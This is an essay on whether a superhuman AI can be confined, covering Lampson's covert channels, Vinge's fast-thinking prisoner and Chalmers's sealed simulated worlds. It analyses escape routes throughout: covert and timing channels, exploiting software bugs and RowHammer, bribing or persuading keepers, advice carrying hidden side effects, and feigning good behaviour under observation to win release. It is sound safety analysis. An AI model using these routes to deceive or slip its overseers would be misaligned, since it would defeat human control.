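# Can a Superhuman Mind Be Confined? Isolated Machines, Simulated Worlds and Restricted Channels

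## What confinement is and how information leaks

In computing, confinement means running a program so that it can affect and learn about the outside only in ways its keepers allow. The keepers are the people who operate the barrier and can loosen it. Computer scientists took up the problem in the early 1970s, when they wanted to run other people's software on private data without exposing the data. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) later applied the idea to the harder case of a superhuman mind, one that far exceeds the best human minds at nearly all intellectual work. They ask whether people can study and use a machine that stays behind a barrier when it may be cleverer than its makers and its aims are uncertain. Some writers say "boxing" or "containment" instead, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) treats these terms as synonyms.

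In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the mathematician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design machines better than itself. People would then never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control." Good found it curious that people so seldom made this point outside science fiction. He suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much as the economist J. M. Keynes, but was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative.

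Good's condition is somewhat circular, since the instructions for controlling the machine come from the machine itself. Confinement is the plan for when nobody knows whether the machine is docile. Its operators shut it in first and find out about its aims afterwards. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, dismissed this plan as "intrinsically impractical". Whether he was right depends in large part on what a barrier has to stop, and the best account of that was published twenty years before his essay.

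### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs a borrowed program, the service, on confidential data, as when a firm feeds its accounts to a tax program that somebody else owns. Ordinary access controls can stop the service from reading files the customer has not offered, but the service may still do its job badly or pass the customer's data to its owner. Bad work at least leaves wrong answers as evidence, while the customer will generally see no sign of a leak. Lampson wanted rules that would prevent any program, including a malicious one, from leaking data, and he accepted that some programs might not work under them.

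The service can keep the data until its owner next calls it, write the data to a file the owner can read, or send the owner a message. A less obvious leak is the bill, because the owner has to receive a copy. If the service calculates the amount, it can choose one that carries a message. For example, it might charge $40.17 instead of the correct $40.12 to pass on something about the customer's accounts. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce this leak to a few bits, or a few tens of bits. Eliminating it would take more drastic measures.

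In another of his examples, the service leaks data without writing it anywhere. Many operating systems don't let one program write to a file while another has it open. The service either opens a file or leaves it closed, and the owner's program reads a one or a zero from whether its own attempt to open the file succeeds. The service uses a second file to signal that a bit is ready, and the owner's program uses a third to signal that it has received the bit, so the service can send a stream of bits. In the last example, the service varies how hard it works the machine, and another program detects the change in speed. That signal is noisy, but codes from information theory can get a message through reliably as long as the effect, however faint, is not zero.

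Lampson sorted these routes into three kinds. *Storage channels* are places that the service can write to and an outside program can read, such as file locks. *Legitimate channels* are outputs the service is supposed to produce, such as the bill. *Covert channels* are effects not intended for communication, such as the load on the machine. Millen notes in *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* that specialists later came to use "covert" for both storage and timing channels, and "information hiding" for messages concealed in permitted output. His standard example is a picture that carries a secret in the two lowest-order bits of its pixels, where no viewer would notice the change. In the wider modern sense, a covert channel is any shared resource or side effect that someone deliberately uses to send a message. A side channel is a physical or timing effect of computing that unintentionally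 carries information.

Lampson's remedies start with a program that keeps no memory from one call to the next. The simplest rule he offered was *total isolation*, under which a confined program calls no other program. This is enough for confinement, but Lampson called it "quite impractical". A program can hardly run without asking the operating system for something, and innocent-looking requests can leak information, as the file locks show. Services that the operating system provides unasked, such as dividing up processor time, can also leak information.

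He therefore allowed calls to programs the customer trusts, required every other program in the chain to be confined as well, and made the trusted operating system responsible for finding and blocking each channel. For legitimate and covert channels the principle is *masking*, which means that the customer determines everything the service puts into them. This includes the bill. The customer works out the charge from published prices and the service may refuse the job, as with industrial purchase orders. *Enforcement* means that the operating system makes the program's visible behaviour match what the customer specified, if necessary by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk activity.

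Lampson doubted that there would be a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity, and his own examples were all the kinds he could think of. He conceded that enforcement might be expensive, and that a customer willing to accept some leakage would find it cheaper to limit the capacity of the covert channels. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) reads him as suspecting that guaranteed confinement may be routinely impossible. That reading is more pessimistic than Lampson's note, because he thought the number of channels was large but finite and argued that people could write a trustworthy operating system.

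### What it costs to close a channel

Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that storage and legitimate channels can be closed with little effect on efficiency, but that closing the covert channel brings "a direct and unreasonable performance penalty" (quoted in Hook, *Confinement*, 2007). The covert channel is hard to close because any program that can tell how long things take can read a signal from delays. Lipner considered giving each program a virtual clock that advances only with the program's own activity, but, as Purdue University's *Information Flow, Confinement & Covert Channels* explains, the system's users still have their own clocks. Hiding the clock from the program isn't enough either, because Lipner also observed that a process can estimate time by counting the instructions it has executed (Shmatikov, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*).

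In the old time-sharing system Multics, one channel arose because the scheduler lent spare processor time to whoever wanted it, so one user could detect another's demand as a delay. Closing the channel would have wasted processor time because, according to Multicians, the scheduler would have had to assign fixed time slots in advance and leave the processor idle whenever a slot's holder didn't need it.

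Later engineers found that slowing a leak can reduce performance much less than stopping it. Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*, a manual for the US National Computer Security Center, describes "fuzzy time", which randomises the relation between a program's clock and real time. On a VAX computer it reduced performance by about 5 to 6 percent. So Lipner's verdict holds for closing timing channels but is too harsh for narrowing them. Gligor also says that covert channels will exist as long as programs share processors, memory or the connections between them, however carefully the designers specify the trusted software.

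Official US policy accepted limiting covert channels instead of closing them all. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, from the Defense Department's criteria for trusted computers, rates channels by bandwidth, the number of bits a channel can carry in a given time. More than 100 bits a second counts as high, because many computer terminals ran at about that speed. Less than one bit a second is acceptable in most settings, though the guideline recommends that systems be able to log the use of any channel faster than one bit in ten seconds. The current federal catalogue of security controls takes a similar approach. Under its entry on covert channels, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SC-31*, developers should look for such channels and estimate their maximum bandwidth, but none of the catalogue's standard baselines includes this entry.

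Even a low leak rate may not be safe. Millen pointed out that the most valuable thing on a computer may be a 512-bit encryption key. At the "acceptable" rate of one bit a second, the whole key would leak in under nine minutes.

### When the confined program is a superhuman mind

Lampson's service is fixed code. If it contains a trick, a person put it there, and the trick will not improve while the program runs. Yampolskiy (2011) restated the problem for artificial intelligence in *Leakproofing the singularity*. He claimed only that his protocol "might delay" harm while people benefited from the machine. His caution is understandable, because several of Lampson's assumptions fail together for an AI.

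The mind may look for channels itself. In *The AGI Containment Problem*, Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy (2016) show how this could happen without any hostility. They imagine an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, whose only aim is a high score in *Super Mario Brothers*. Human players have already found bugs in the game that let them run their own code and set the score to the largest number its memory can hold. An observant machine would find the same bugs and treat them as an ordinary part of its world. It might then discover that the program around the game can register an even higher score, break into that program, and end up running code on the server. They also mention RowHammer, a technique in which an ordinary-looking computation disturbs the memory hardware and corrupts data it has no permission to touch.

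This case is hypothetical, but it bears on the weakest point in Lampson's scheme. The defence depends on listing every channel and blocking each one, and Lampson could list only the channels he thought of. That may be enough against a programmer of similar ingenuity, but it probably won't be against a mind far better than its keepers at finding channels.

Such a mind could also choose what to send. A limit on capacity is reassuring if the leaked bits are a random part of a large record. Schroeder de Witt argues that it is no longer reassuring when sender and receiver are both strategic, because they can use the whole capacity to send the most damaging fact. Suppose the secret is a customer's financial file and what matters is whether she is likely to default on a loan. One bit is enough if the receiver already understands what it refers to. On this account, a limit on leakage limits harm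 only if the sender is not strategic, the two parties lack the shared background to single out the damaging fact, or the remaining capacity is too small to convey it. The argument is conceptual and requires a receiver who is part of the arrangement. A mind with copies of itself outside would very likely have such a receiver, though one confined alone may not.

Lampson defined a confined program as one that can transmit information to nobody except its caller. He had no reason to worry about the caller, who was only getting an answer about her own data. When the confined program is a superhuman mind, the caller is its keeper, who can release it, so the channel Lampson left open becomes dangerous. Masking can't secure this channel. It works for a bill, which a customer can calculate in advance, but keepers who could work out the mind's answers in advance would not need the mind. *AI Safety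 Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) gives the example of an AI that offers a guard a cure for a relative's incurable disease in return for its freedom. Babcock and colleagues conclude that above some level of intelligence nobody should hold two-way conversations with an untrusted machine, and that above a higher level even its log files need careful handling.

The last difference is in the consequences of failure. The bits-per-second guideline treats leakage as gradual and relies on audits to catch and correct it. That approach does not work for release, meaning any event that gives the confined mind wider access to the outside, because a mind that has copied itself to computers its keepers do not control may be impossible to recover, whatever a later audit shows. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) similarly rate the failures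 of narrow AI systems as no more critical than ordinary security failures, but those of general AI as fundamentally different in impact. Testing does not solve this problem because, as Babcock and colleagues observe, the tests that would show whether a machine is safe to test may themselves be unsafe.

### Machines, worlds and channels

Proposals for confining such a mind take three main forms, and a serious design would probably combine them.

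The *isolated machine* is a computer whose connections are removed or controlled. The usual measure is an air gap, meaning the computer has no network connection to the outside. *Guillotine* (2025) restricts access inside the computer, using a hypervisor (a layer of software that controls a program's access to the hardware) and processors that cannot read or alter the memory pages that hold the model's code and learned parameters. Babcock and colleagues argue that an air gap alone is not enough. Developers make unplanned connections to get round technical problems, a computer gives off radio signals that depend on what it is computing, and the gap does not protect the test equipment from the machine being tested.

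A *simulated world* is a computed environment that the mind perceives and acts in instead of ours, while the keepers watch from outside. Ideally, the mind never learns that an outside exists. The drawback is that a mind that knows nothing about the real world cannot help with real problems, a point that *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) takes from the philosopher David Chalmers.

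With a *restricted channel*, the mind can say very little to our world, even if it knows a great deal about it. The usual example is the oracle, an AI whose only permitted action is to answer questions. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* rates oracles as strictly safer than AIs with general powers to act, but still not particularly safe, since people can fall into traps, be manipulated or come to depend on the answers. A keeper can restrict the channel further, to a few multiple-choice replies. Babcock and colleagues think this would stop a machine from talking its way out but would also severely reduce its usefulness.

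These designs differ in whether they most need to stop information getting out or getting in. Lampson considered only secrets getting out. Gligor points out that covert channels matter just as much when a barrier is meant to keep untrusted information out. In Gligor's example, a program that prints a company's cheques contains hidden hostile code. An outsider with no authority over payments can signal to that code through a covert channel and so decide who gets paid.

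An inward leak is anything a confined mind learns that its keepers meant to withhold, such as the fact that it is being tested, what software surrounds it, or who is on duty. The AI safety survey that describes the bribed guard warns that knowledge of the outside could help an AI find and exploit weaknesses. Babcock and colleagues mention ordinary sources of such leaks, including deleted files that remain readable in a disk's free space and information left over from an earlier test. A simulated world depends above all on stopping inward leaks, since one good clue may show the AI that its world is simulated. A restricted channel lets much of this information in and relies for its safety on how little comes out. Strictly, "leakproof" means allowing no leak in either direction.

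Outward and inward flows of information are also hard to separate. In Lampson's file-lock example, the owner's program has to signal that it has received each bit, so information flows back to the service throughout the leak. Gligor generalizes this to any sender and receiver that stay in step by signalling to each other, because those signals carry information both ways. A confined mind that found such an outward channel would also learn that something outside was answering.

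## Vinge's thought experiment of the fast-thinking prisoner

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge argued against confinement in response to the engineer K. Eric Drexler. By Vinge's account, Drexler agreed that superhuman minds were coming and threatened people's place in the world. But Drexler thought people could surround such a mind with rules or physical barriers, then examine its results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution". To show that the caution would fail, he imagined a prisoner in a house.

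### Drexler's sealed laboratory

Drexler (1986), in *Engines of Creation*, wrote mainly about assemblers, hypothetical molecule-sized machines that would build things, including copies of themselves. He expected attempts to stop the research to fail, so he wanted the democracies to keep their technical lead and use it to gain time. One of his tactics was a sealed assembler laboratory, where researchers could run experiments and receive the results as information, but from which no dangerous device could escape. He also proposed deliberately limiting what assemblers could do and keeping the details of their early development secret. These measures had to work only until engineers had built "active shields", automated defences that would give permanent protection.

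A sealed laboratory can contain a dangerous object while letting information pass through its walls fairly safely, as long as the people outside decide what to build from it. But a mind produces information and could use it to do harm, so Vinge's prisoner gets out through the same channel that makes the laboratory useful.

Drexler probably did not mean this design for minds. Vinge cited the book without a page number, and where Drexler lists his tactics, he describes sealing a laboratory. For the power that advanced AI would bring, he relied on institutions with checks and balances, open to public scrutiny. Vinge therefore seems to have extended the idea himself, and his objection, even if it is sound, does not apply to the laboratory. Drexler later removed much of the need for the laboratory. In *Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), he reported that further study had shown self-replicating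 assemblers to be needlessly complex, inefficient and unnecessary to build.

### The prisoner's argument and its arithmetic

Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves confined to their own houses, with limited data access to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. He had "little doubt" that over some years of the prisoner's time the prisoner could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally bring freedom. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

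1. Keepers hold a mind behind a physical barrier and exchange limited data with it.
2. The mind thinks a million times as fast as its keepers.
3. It therefore has years to think in what is, for them, a very short time.
4. In those years it can work out advice that the keepers will find helpful and that will also, as a side effect, free it.
5. The keepers follow the advice, and the mind gets out.

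Vinge left the last step unstated, but the advice can't free the prisoner without it. In the version for *Whole Earth Review* that winter, the prisoner comes up with "a way to escape", which could equally mean picking the lock. The symposium wording is a better argument because it specifies a route, in which the prisoner sends only what it has permission to send and the keepers open the door themselves.

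A year lasts about 31.6 million seconds, so a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than normal lives through a year while about 32 seconds pass outside. With a smaller speed-up, the outside time is proportionally longer.

| Prisoner's speed relative to keepers | Outside time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one outside day | Subjective length of a keeper's ten-second pause |
|---|---|---|---|
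| 100 times | 3.7 days | 100 days | 17 minutes |
| 1,000 times | 8.8 hours | 2.7 years | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 times | 32 seconds | 2,700 years | 116 days |

At the highest speed, the prisoner would find conversation extremely slow. If a keeper spoke at 150 words a minute, the prisoner would hear one word every four or five days. If the prisoner sent out a 2,000-word report and the keeper took eight minutes to read it, the prisoner would wait fifteen years for a reaction. The keepers, meanwhile, would have very little time to notice anything. The prisoner could do ten years of planning in just over five minutes, and a fifteen-minute coffee break would give it 28 years. Matching its hours of thought would take a million people thinking at once, and even they could not carry a single line of thought as far as one mind can in a thousand years.

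Vinge chose a million only as an illustration. But he expected the software for a mind to arrive after hardware much more powerful than the brain, which suggests that such a mind could run fast from the start. The argument also holds at a much smaller ratio. At a thousand to one, the prisoner still gets 2.7 years of thought each day, although the keepers have hours instead of seconds to grow suspicious.

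### Thought in place of evidence

The channel carries the same number of bits in an outside day however fast the prisoner thinks. If it carries *B* bits in each second of outside time, it carries only *B*/1,000,000 bits in each second that the prisoner experiences, so a million times as much thought can go into each bit. At one bit a second, the rate acceptable in most settings under the US guideline on covert channels, the prisoner would experience a wait of eleven and a half days for each bit. A page of plain text, at about 16,000 bits, would take nearly four and a half hours to arrive, or some 500 years of the prisoner's time.

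The argument therefore works only if thought can make up for missing evidence. Vinge's general reason for believing that it can was that people test possibilities in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, which has to try everything out in the world. But this works only as well as the thinker's model of the world. However long the prisoner reasons from known physics and psychology, it cannot deduce who is on duty tonight or which computer will run the program it recommends.

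It may not need many such facts. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million (2²⁰ is 1,048,576), and a prisoner with centuries to choose its questions would choose them well. Keepers also give facts away unprompted, because every question they ask reveals something about what they want and what they do not know. And the prisoner can look for advice that would work whichever keeper is on duty. Long thought can therefore probably make up for much of the missing data, but not all of it. If a fact that never comes through the channel determines which of two plans would work, the prisoner cannot tell which by thinking longer.

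The thought experiment may make escape look easier than it would be for a machine, because readers who imagine themselves in the house bring a lifetime's knowledge of people, doors and prisons. A machine might know much less about its keepers, or much more if its makers had trained it on a large part of human writing. The prisoner is also an extrapolation from ideas about human thinking. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler argued that early discussions of advanced AI had to rely on such extrapolation because the AI of the time was so rudimentary, and that people should now revise their models in the light of real systems.

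Slow feedback is a bigger problem when the plan requires the keepers to build something. Twenty exchanges of five minutes each take 100 minutes outside and 190 years inside, which a very patient mind might bear. If the prisoner designs a machine that takes a month to build, it waits 82,000 years. Vinge thought that a sped-up human mind would probably "burn out" in a few weeks of outside time. Later in the same essay he wrote that a mind that stayed at the same capacity would look like a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, which at a million to one is a day or two outside. By his estimates, such a prisoner has to act quickly. Its best chance is probably software, which the keepers can run as soon as it arrives. Keepers who left the prisoner alone for a month might find it no longer able to escape, but they would get nothing useful from it either.

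### What the keepers do with the advice

The keepers don't have to follow the prisoner's advice. They could read it without acting on it, refuse whole categories of it, or study it for ten years before doing anything. They could also accept only what they can check. They can go through a mathematical proof line by line without trusting the prisoner. A computer chip design is harder to check, because the chip may do everything the prisoner promised and also something nobody thought to test for.

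This is why "incidentally" matters so much in Vinge's sentence. The advice may really help the keepers. They check it for the benefit they asked for, find it, and miss the side effect.

Drexler discussed a milder form of this problem, with human experts in the prisoner's place. He argued that most citizens cannot judge technical claims, so they judge the source. He wanted new fact-finding institutions, modelled on the courts, the free press and the scientific community, so that a democracy could use experts without handing them control. Such institutions work partly because the experts have roughly equal ability and can catch one another's errors and lies. Nobody outside the house could catch the prisoner's within a reasonable time, except perhaps another mind of the same speed, which the keepers would also have to trust.

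The risk of release grows each time the keepers follow the prisoner's advice. Suppose, for illustration, that each piece of advice has an independent one-in-a-hundred chance of containing a side effect that frees the prisoner. The chance of at least one release in *n* pieces is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 percent after 100 pieces and over 99 percent after 500. The real figure for a single piece could be far lower or far higher, and keepers might improve with practice, but a single mistake is enough to free the prisoner. Keepers who want one narrow answer therefore face much less risk than keepers who want a steady supply of inventions.

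### Who sets the clock

Vinge assumed the speed difference in his thought experiment. With a real machine, the keepers would presumably control the power supply and the processor, and could run the mind as slowly as they liked. In the same essay, Vinge mentioned the "far-fetched possibility" of getting a human equivalent out of weak hardware, if people would settle for a being who was literally slow. He found this far-fetched because he expected the hardware to be ready before the software, which doesn't rule out keepers slowing down fast hardware.

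They could also stop the machine between messages. The prisoner would then experience no wait, and the keepers could take a week over each reply without giving it 19,000 years to plan its next message. The keepers need to control how much thinking time the prisoner gets for each exchange. If they let it run for one second, it gets eleven and a half days. To limit it to an hour, they have to stop it after 3.6 milliseconds, which is easy for a computer but impossible for a person operating a switch. The timer therefore has to be automatic and out of the prisoner's reach.

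This remedy seems to me the best reply to the argument as Vinge framed it, but it has drawbacks. Stopping the clock during the keepers' long pauses also spares the prisoner boredom that might have worn it out, and the prisoner can resume a half-made plan after each stop. More seriously, speed is much of what the keepers wanted. A human-like mind that runs at human speed is no longer superhuman, and the more the keepers slow it down, the less work it does for them. The keepers may also feel that slowing it down is too risky. Drexler wrote that with swift replicators or advanced AI "a lag of a single day could be fatal", and Vinge argued separately, when discussing rules built into the machine, that competition favours the less restrained model.

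### Impractical, but not impossible

The thought experiment shows at most that confinement is impractical. Keepers could block this route to release by never acting on anything the prisoner sent, or by running it too slowly to plan. Lampson had already judged total isolation impractical for ordinary programs. Vinge added, with the word "intrinsically", that the difficulty comes from the arrangement itself and better locks would not fix it, because the output the keepers want is also the prisoner's means of escape. This is a persuasive objection to using a confined mind freely and for a long time, but a much less persuasive one against keepers who ask for little and wait a long time before using the answers.

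"Little doubt" is also Vinge's judgment about how the story would end. He didn't estimate how likely the advice is to exist, to pass through the channel or to survive inspection, and a reader who thinks any of these improbable can reject his conclusion without disputing anything else he says. Vinge had once suggested that after superhuman minds arrived, people could attain any goal they could state and objectively measure. Michael Nielsen, commenting on Vinge's essay, pointed to limits that physics and the theory of computation would place on any mind. In a 1998 reply, Vinge agreed that Nielsen had good examples of clear goals that would stay out of reach. Escape may be one of these goals for some houses and not for others.

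Vinge neither withdrew nor expanded his claim about confinement in these later writings. When he annotated the essay in 2003, he left the passage unchanged and added no comment on it. He did distinguish between a hard takeoff, in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, and a soft takeoff, which takes decades and leaves more room for "thoughtful experimentation". The difference matters for confinement because keepers in a soft takeoff could practise on weaker minds first.

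Vinge also thought a mind could be kept at work against its interests. His 1993 essay describes human-level minds serving as components of larger ones. In the slides for a 2005 talk, *Hardware Trends and Software Futures*, he thought it very likely that "plenty of unpleasant jobs" would remain for creatures of about human intelligence, and he listed this among nightmares drawn from the way people treat animals. In these scenarios the keepers are more intelligent than the minds they control, whereas he thought it impractical for slower minds to hold a faster one.

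### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge called the prisoner's advantage *weak superhumanity*, meaning a human-like mind that runs much faster. *Strong superhumanity* would be a mind that is better in kind. He found it hard to describe such a mind, so he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. At a million times normal speed, those years would take less than nine hours, and the dog would presumably still not understand the lock on the door. He allowed that rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result.

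The dog example somewhat weakens the argument about the prisoner. If extra time cannot give a dog a human insight, it should not give a human-like mind an insight beyond human reach. Vinge made a similar point about uploads, which are human minds copied into computers, in *Singularity*, a 1998 message to a mailing list. He wrote that speeding them up would give only weak superhumanity and that the uploads "would not become much greater within themselves", though to the outside world they would still be superhuman in a sense. So the prisoner in the house can find a way out only if a human could have found it, given enough time.

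That gives the keepers only limited comfort. A barrier that no human could get past with unlimited time would also hold a weakly superhuman mind, but many practical barriers work only because an attacker runs out of time or patience. A puzzle that would occupy a clever person for a year would occupy this prisoner for 32 seconds.

Vinge thought the strong kind was the better guide to the future, yet his argument about confinement covers only the weak kind. He presumably meant it as a lower bound, since if speed alone is enough to escape, a better mind should escape more easily. This is plausible if the better mind is at least as fast as the prisoner and knows as much about people, but a mind could be strongly superhuman in mathematics and still know very little about its keepers. The arithmetic does not carry over to the strong kind, because nobody has a figure for how much better in kind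 one mind is than another. Slowing the clock, the most promising remedy, does not fully carry over either. It removes all of a weakly superhuman mind's advantage but only part of a strongly superhuman one's, because the strong mind can quickly see things its keepers would never see, even without extra time to think.

Much then depends on whether the keepers could understand what such a mind told them. The economist Robin Hanson, another of the commentators in 1998, held that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. If he is right, keepers who control the clock can take as long as they need over each piece of advice. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument" against this. His intuition was still that there could be minds people could not comprehend, but he found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible,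 in which the self-aware part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a person and would draw on an enormous unconscious apparatus that correlates vast amounts of information. The result would be "a lot like a human", with extraordinarily good intuition. Keepers could talk with such a mind normally and follow everything it said, but they could not check the intuitions behind its advice.

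## Philosophical arguments about sealed simulated worlds

The prisoner in Vinge's thought experiment knows that it has masters and can guess what they want. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) considered withholding that knowledge. If a mind grows up in a simulated world and never learns that anything lies outside, it has nobody to persuade and no reason to try to escape. Chalmers concluded that this approach could not succeed completely, but still recommended it for the early stages of machine intelligence.

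His advice depends on how capable the machine is. He uses *AI* for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, *AI+* for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and *AI++* for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. An AI+ is already superhuman, but it may be only slightly better than the best human mind.

### Chalmers's leakproof singularity

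Chalmers wanted people to check that a machine was benign before giving it free access to their world. Checking a robot this way would be dangerous, because it would compete with people for space and energy and could physically hurt them. A mind in a simulated world can do as it likes there without acting directly on ours. Simulation also suited the way Chalmers expected machine intelligence to arise. Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, reported that Chalmers, in the talk that preceded the paper, favoured simulated evolution as the route to AI. That evolution would happen in a simulated world.

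He called the ideal a *leakproof singularity*. A singularity here is a rapid growth in intelligence as each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. The keepers would write the laws of the simulated world so that nothing its inhabitants did could open a way out. AI+ might design better successors there until AI++ appeared. The keepers would watch throughout and then decide whether to let anything out.

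Chalmers immediately objected to his own ideal. A mind is of no use or interest to people unless they can at least observe it, and observation carries information out of the simulated world and affects whoever receives it. A truly leakproof singularity is therefore "impossible, or at least pointless". The laws of the simulated world may allow no exit, but the keepers can presumably release the mind by connecting it to the internet or giving it a robot body. Many of the benefits they hope for depend on their doing so, and the mind could escape by making them want to release it.

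A mind that could talk to its keepers might promise to cure diseases and end poverty, and tell them how many people would die in the coming months if they delayed its release. An AI++ could work out from human psychology which messages would persuade them. Chalmers thought it could also get out without conversation. If it had access to human texts, it could model its observers and behave, inside its own world, in whatever way would lead them to release it.

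The keepers must therefore stop information from leaking in as well as out. In the 2009 talk Chalmers called this the key to a controllable singularity. The keepers should not communicate with the minds or tell them anything about people, but they cannot withhold everything, because they designed the world and a clever inhabitant can learn from the design. Chalmers joked about an "unintelligent design" movement, whose members would search their world for flaws that revealed its creators' weaknesses. Even in a world without visible flaws, a mind could consider that designers might exist and act on that possibility. He concluded that nobody could confine an AI++ this way, and that it "almost certainly will" escape if it wants to.

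He was more hopeful about AI and AI+. His rule of *no red pills* means that designers should build no exit into the simulated world's laws. It is named after the pill that lets people leave a simulated world in the film *The Matrix*. The talk's rule of "no external input" became *minimise input* in the paper, presumably because designers always supply some. *Go slow* means studying each generation of machines before allowing the next. He also advised starting with AI based on human brains if possible, giving other AIs human-friendly values, and making the first ones averse to creating successors. He thought keepers who avoided red pills and communication could reasonably expect to observe the minds for at least an initial period without giving them control over our world. He considered this almost certainly safer than building robots.

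### Does observation give the mind influence?

Chalmers is right that observing a mind affects the observer, but the observed mind does not necessarily control that effect. A smoking volcano, for example, leads people to change their plans without any intention being involved. To influence its keepers deliberately, a mind needs some idea of how they will respond to different actions, so that it can choose the action that will produce the response it wants.

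Suppose the keepers release the mind with probability *r*(*a*) after watching it take action *a*. A mind that knows *r* can choose the action most likely to get it released, while one that knows nothing of *r* acts for other reasons, and its chance of release is the average of *r* over the actions it happens to take. The difference between these two probabilities is how much knowing about the observers improves a mind's chance of release. In both cases, a watched world fails computer scientists' formal definition of no information flow, but only a mind with some knowledge of *r* can exploit the failure.

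The *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, which had published Chalmers's paper, followed it with a symposium of 26 replies. In one of them, the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that we probably live in a simulation ourselves, and that our creators would destroy us before we became clever enough to threaten them. This led Chalmers to refine his point about observation in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). He said that most simulations would probably run unobserved, since their creators might leave millions of them running and gather statistics at the end. He thought that the creators might well find ways to make such runs almost harmless, and that observed simulations carried the greatest danger of leakage. Gathering statistics is also a form of observation, but a mind that can affect only one entry in a table has much less opportunity to influence its creators than a mind that someone watches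 all day.

A mind's ignorance of its observers protects the observers less than the formula suggests, because they choose which minds to release based on good behavior. A selfish mind can exploit this without knowing any human psychology, as long as it suspects that somebody may be judging it and would prefer good conduct. Many people have believed this about their own world. This is probably the best argument for Chalmers's claim that the mere possibility of designers is enough to act on.

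Some dangerous minds would pass without suspecting that they were being judged, if their aims happened to favour cooperation in the simulated world but not in ours. Suppose keepers run 1,000 worlds with one candidate mind in each. One hundred of the minds are benign and always pass. The other 900 are dangerous, and 5 percent of them pass by luck, without needing to know anything about the keepers. The keepers then release the 145 minds that passed, of which 45, or 31 percent, are dangerous.

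The keepers may also learn too little from observation. In the symposium, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter asked whether outsiders would be able to see an intelligence explosion. Chalmers expected even an "inward" explosion to have some external effects, but agreed that outsiders would probably not observe the whole process. In Greg Egan's 2008 story "Crystal Nights", which Yampolskiy (2022) quotes at length in *Hacking the Simulation*, the owner of a simulated world refuses to slow it down. His team has six atomic physicists, and the inhabitants have about a thousand times as many. Before the team can make sense of one device, the inhabitants have moved on to the next, and they eventually leave for a universe of their own, taking the computer hardware with them. The story is not evidence about real machines, but a real keeper could plausibly repeat the owner's mistake of treating a complete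 record of events as an understanding of them.

### What a world gives away about its makers

Chalmers gave no estimate of how much a mind could infer from the design of its world. Two well-known stories suggest it could infer a great deal. In *That Alien Message*, published in 2008, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a human race with an average IQ of 140 that sees the stars change brightness and works out that somebody outside is sending pictures. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] That Alien Message*, the lesson is that a huge team of physicists and cryptographers could deduce something like Galileo's account of gravity from one or two frames. The people in the story then outwit the senders and escape. This takes half a billion years of their time but three days outside, so they live some 60 billion times as fast as their keepers.

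But in this story the keepers send the pictures, teach the inhabitants how to reply and finally give them internet access. They break the rule about input at every stage, so their fate does not show what would happen to keepers who followed it.

In a 1988 book that Yampolskiy also quotes, the roboticist Hans Moravec described how hardware errors could leak information about a computer into the world it simulates. His world runs on the rules of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off. Its inhabitants, the Cellticks, notice that a cell very occasionally breaks the rules, because the computer's memory is overheating. The errors are correlated between distant regions, and the Cellticks use these correlations to map part of the machine, decode its program and learn some of the operator's language. They then arrange a huge region of cells into a message asking for mail. The operator sees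 it on his screen, makes friends with them and lets them out. No designer can promise hardware that never makes an error, so this kind of leak is hard to rule out. But the Cellticks' escape depends on a very long chain of lucky inferences and a friendly operator who is watching.

Cannell (2022), in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, argued that there are limits to what a superintelligent agent could infer from inside a simulated world. An agent whose whole world is an Atari game could know humanity only through vague simulations of entire multiverses, populated mostly by aliens. Very many kinds of maker could have produced the same game, and if the evidence fits all of them equally well, the agent cannot identify the real one, however long it thinks. Cannell, an engineer, accepted that a mind with vast computing power might infer the rough shape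 of the outside world from a single short lifetime. But he estimated that this would take about as much computing as a whole civilisation does, so the agent's keepers would almost certainly notice.

Chalmers's "almost certainly" therefore seems too strong for a bare world. It is much more reasonable for a rich one with human-like bodies, languages and customs, because each of these narrows down who the makers could be.

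A bare simulated world may be too simple to produce a mind. In another symposium reply, *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen argued that intelligence cannot arise in a closed system because it depends on high-bandwidth sensing and acting in the outside world. He expected superhuman intelligence to emerge only from a network of people and machines that he called the "Global Brain". If he is right, a sealed world is safe because no very intelligent mind will ever develop in it. Chalmers answered that designers can simulate a body, surroundings and a culture along with the mind, although this requires more computing. His reply addresses Heylighen's doubt about whether such a mind is possible, but every addition that helps intelligence develop also gives the inhabitants more information about their makers.

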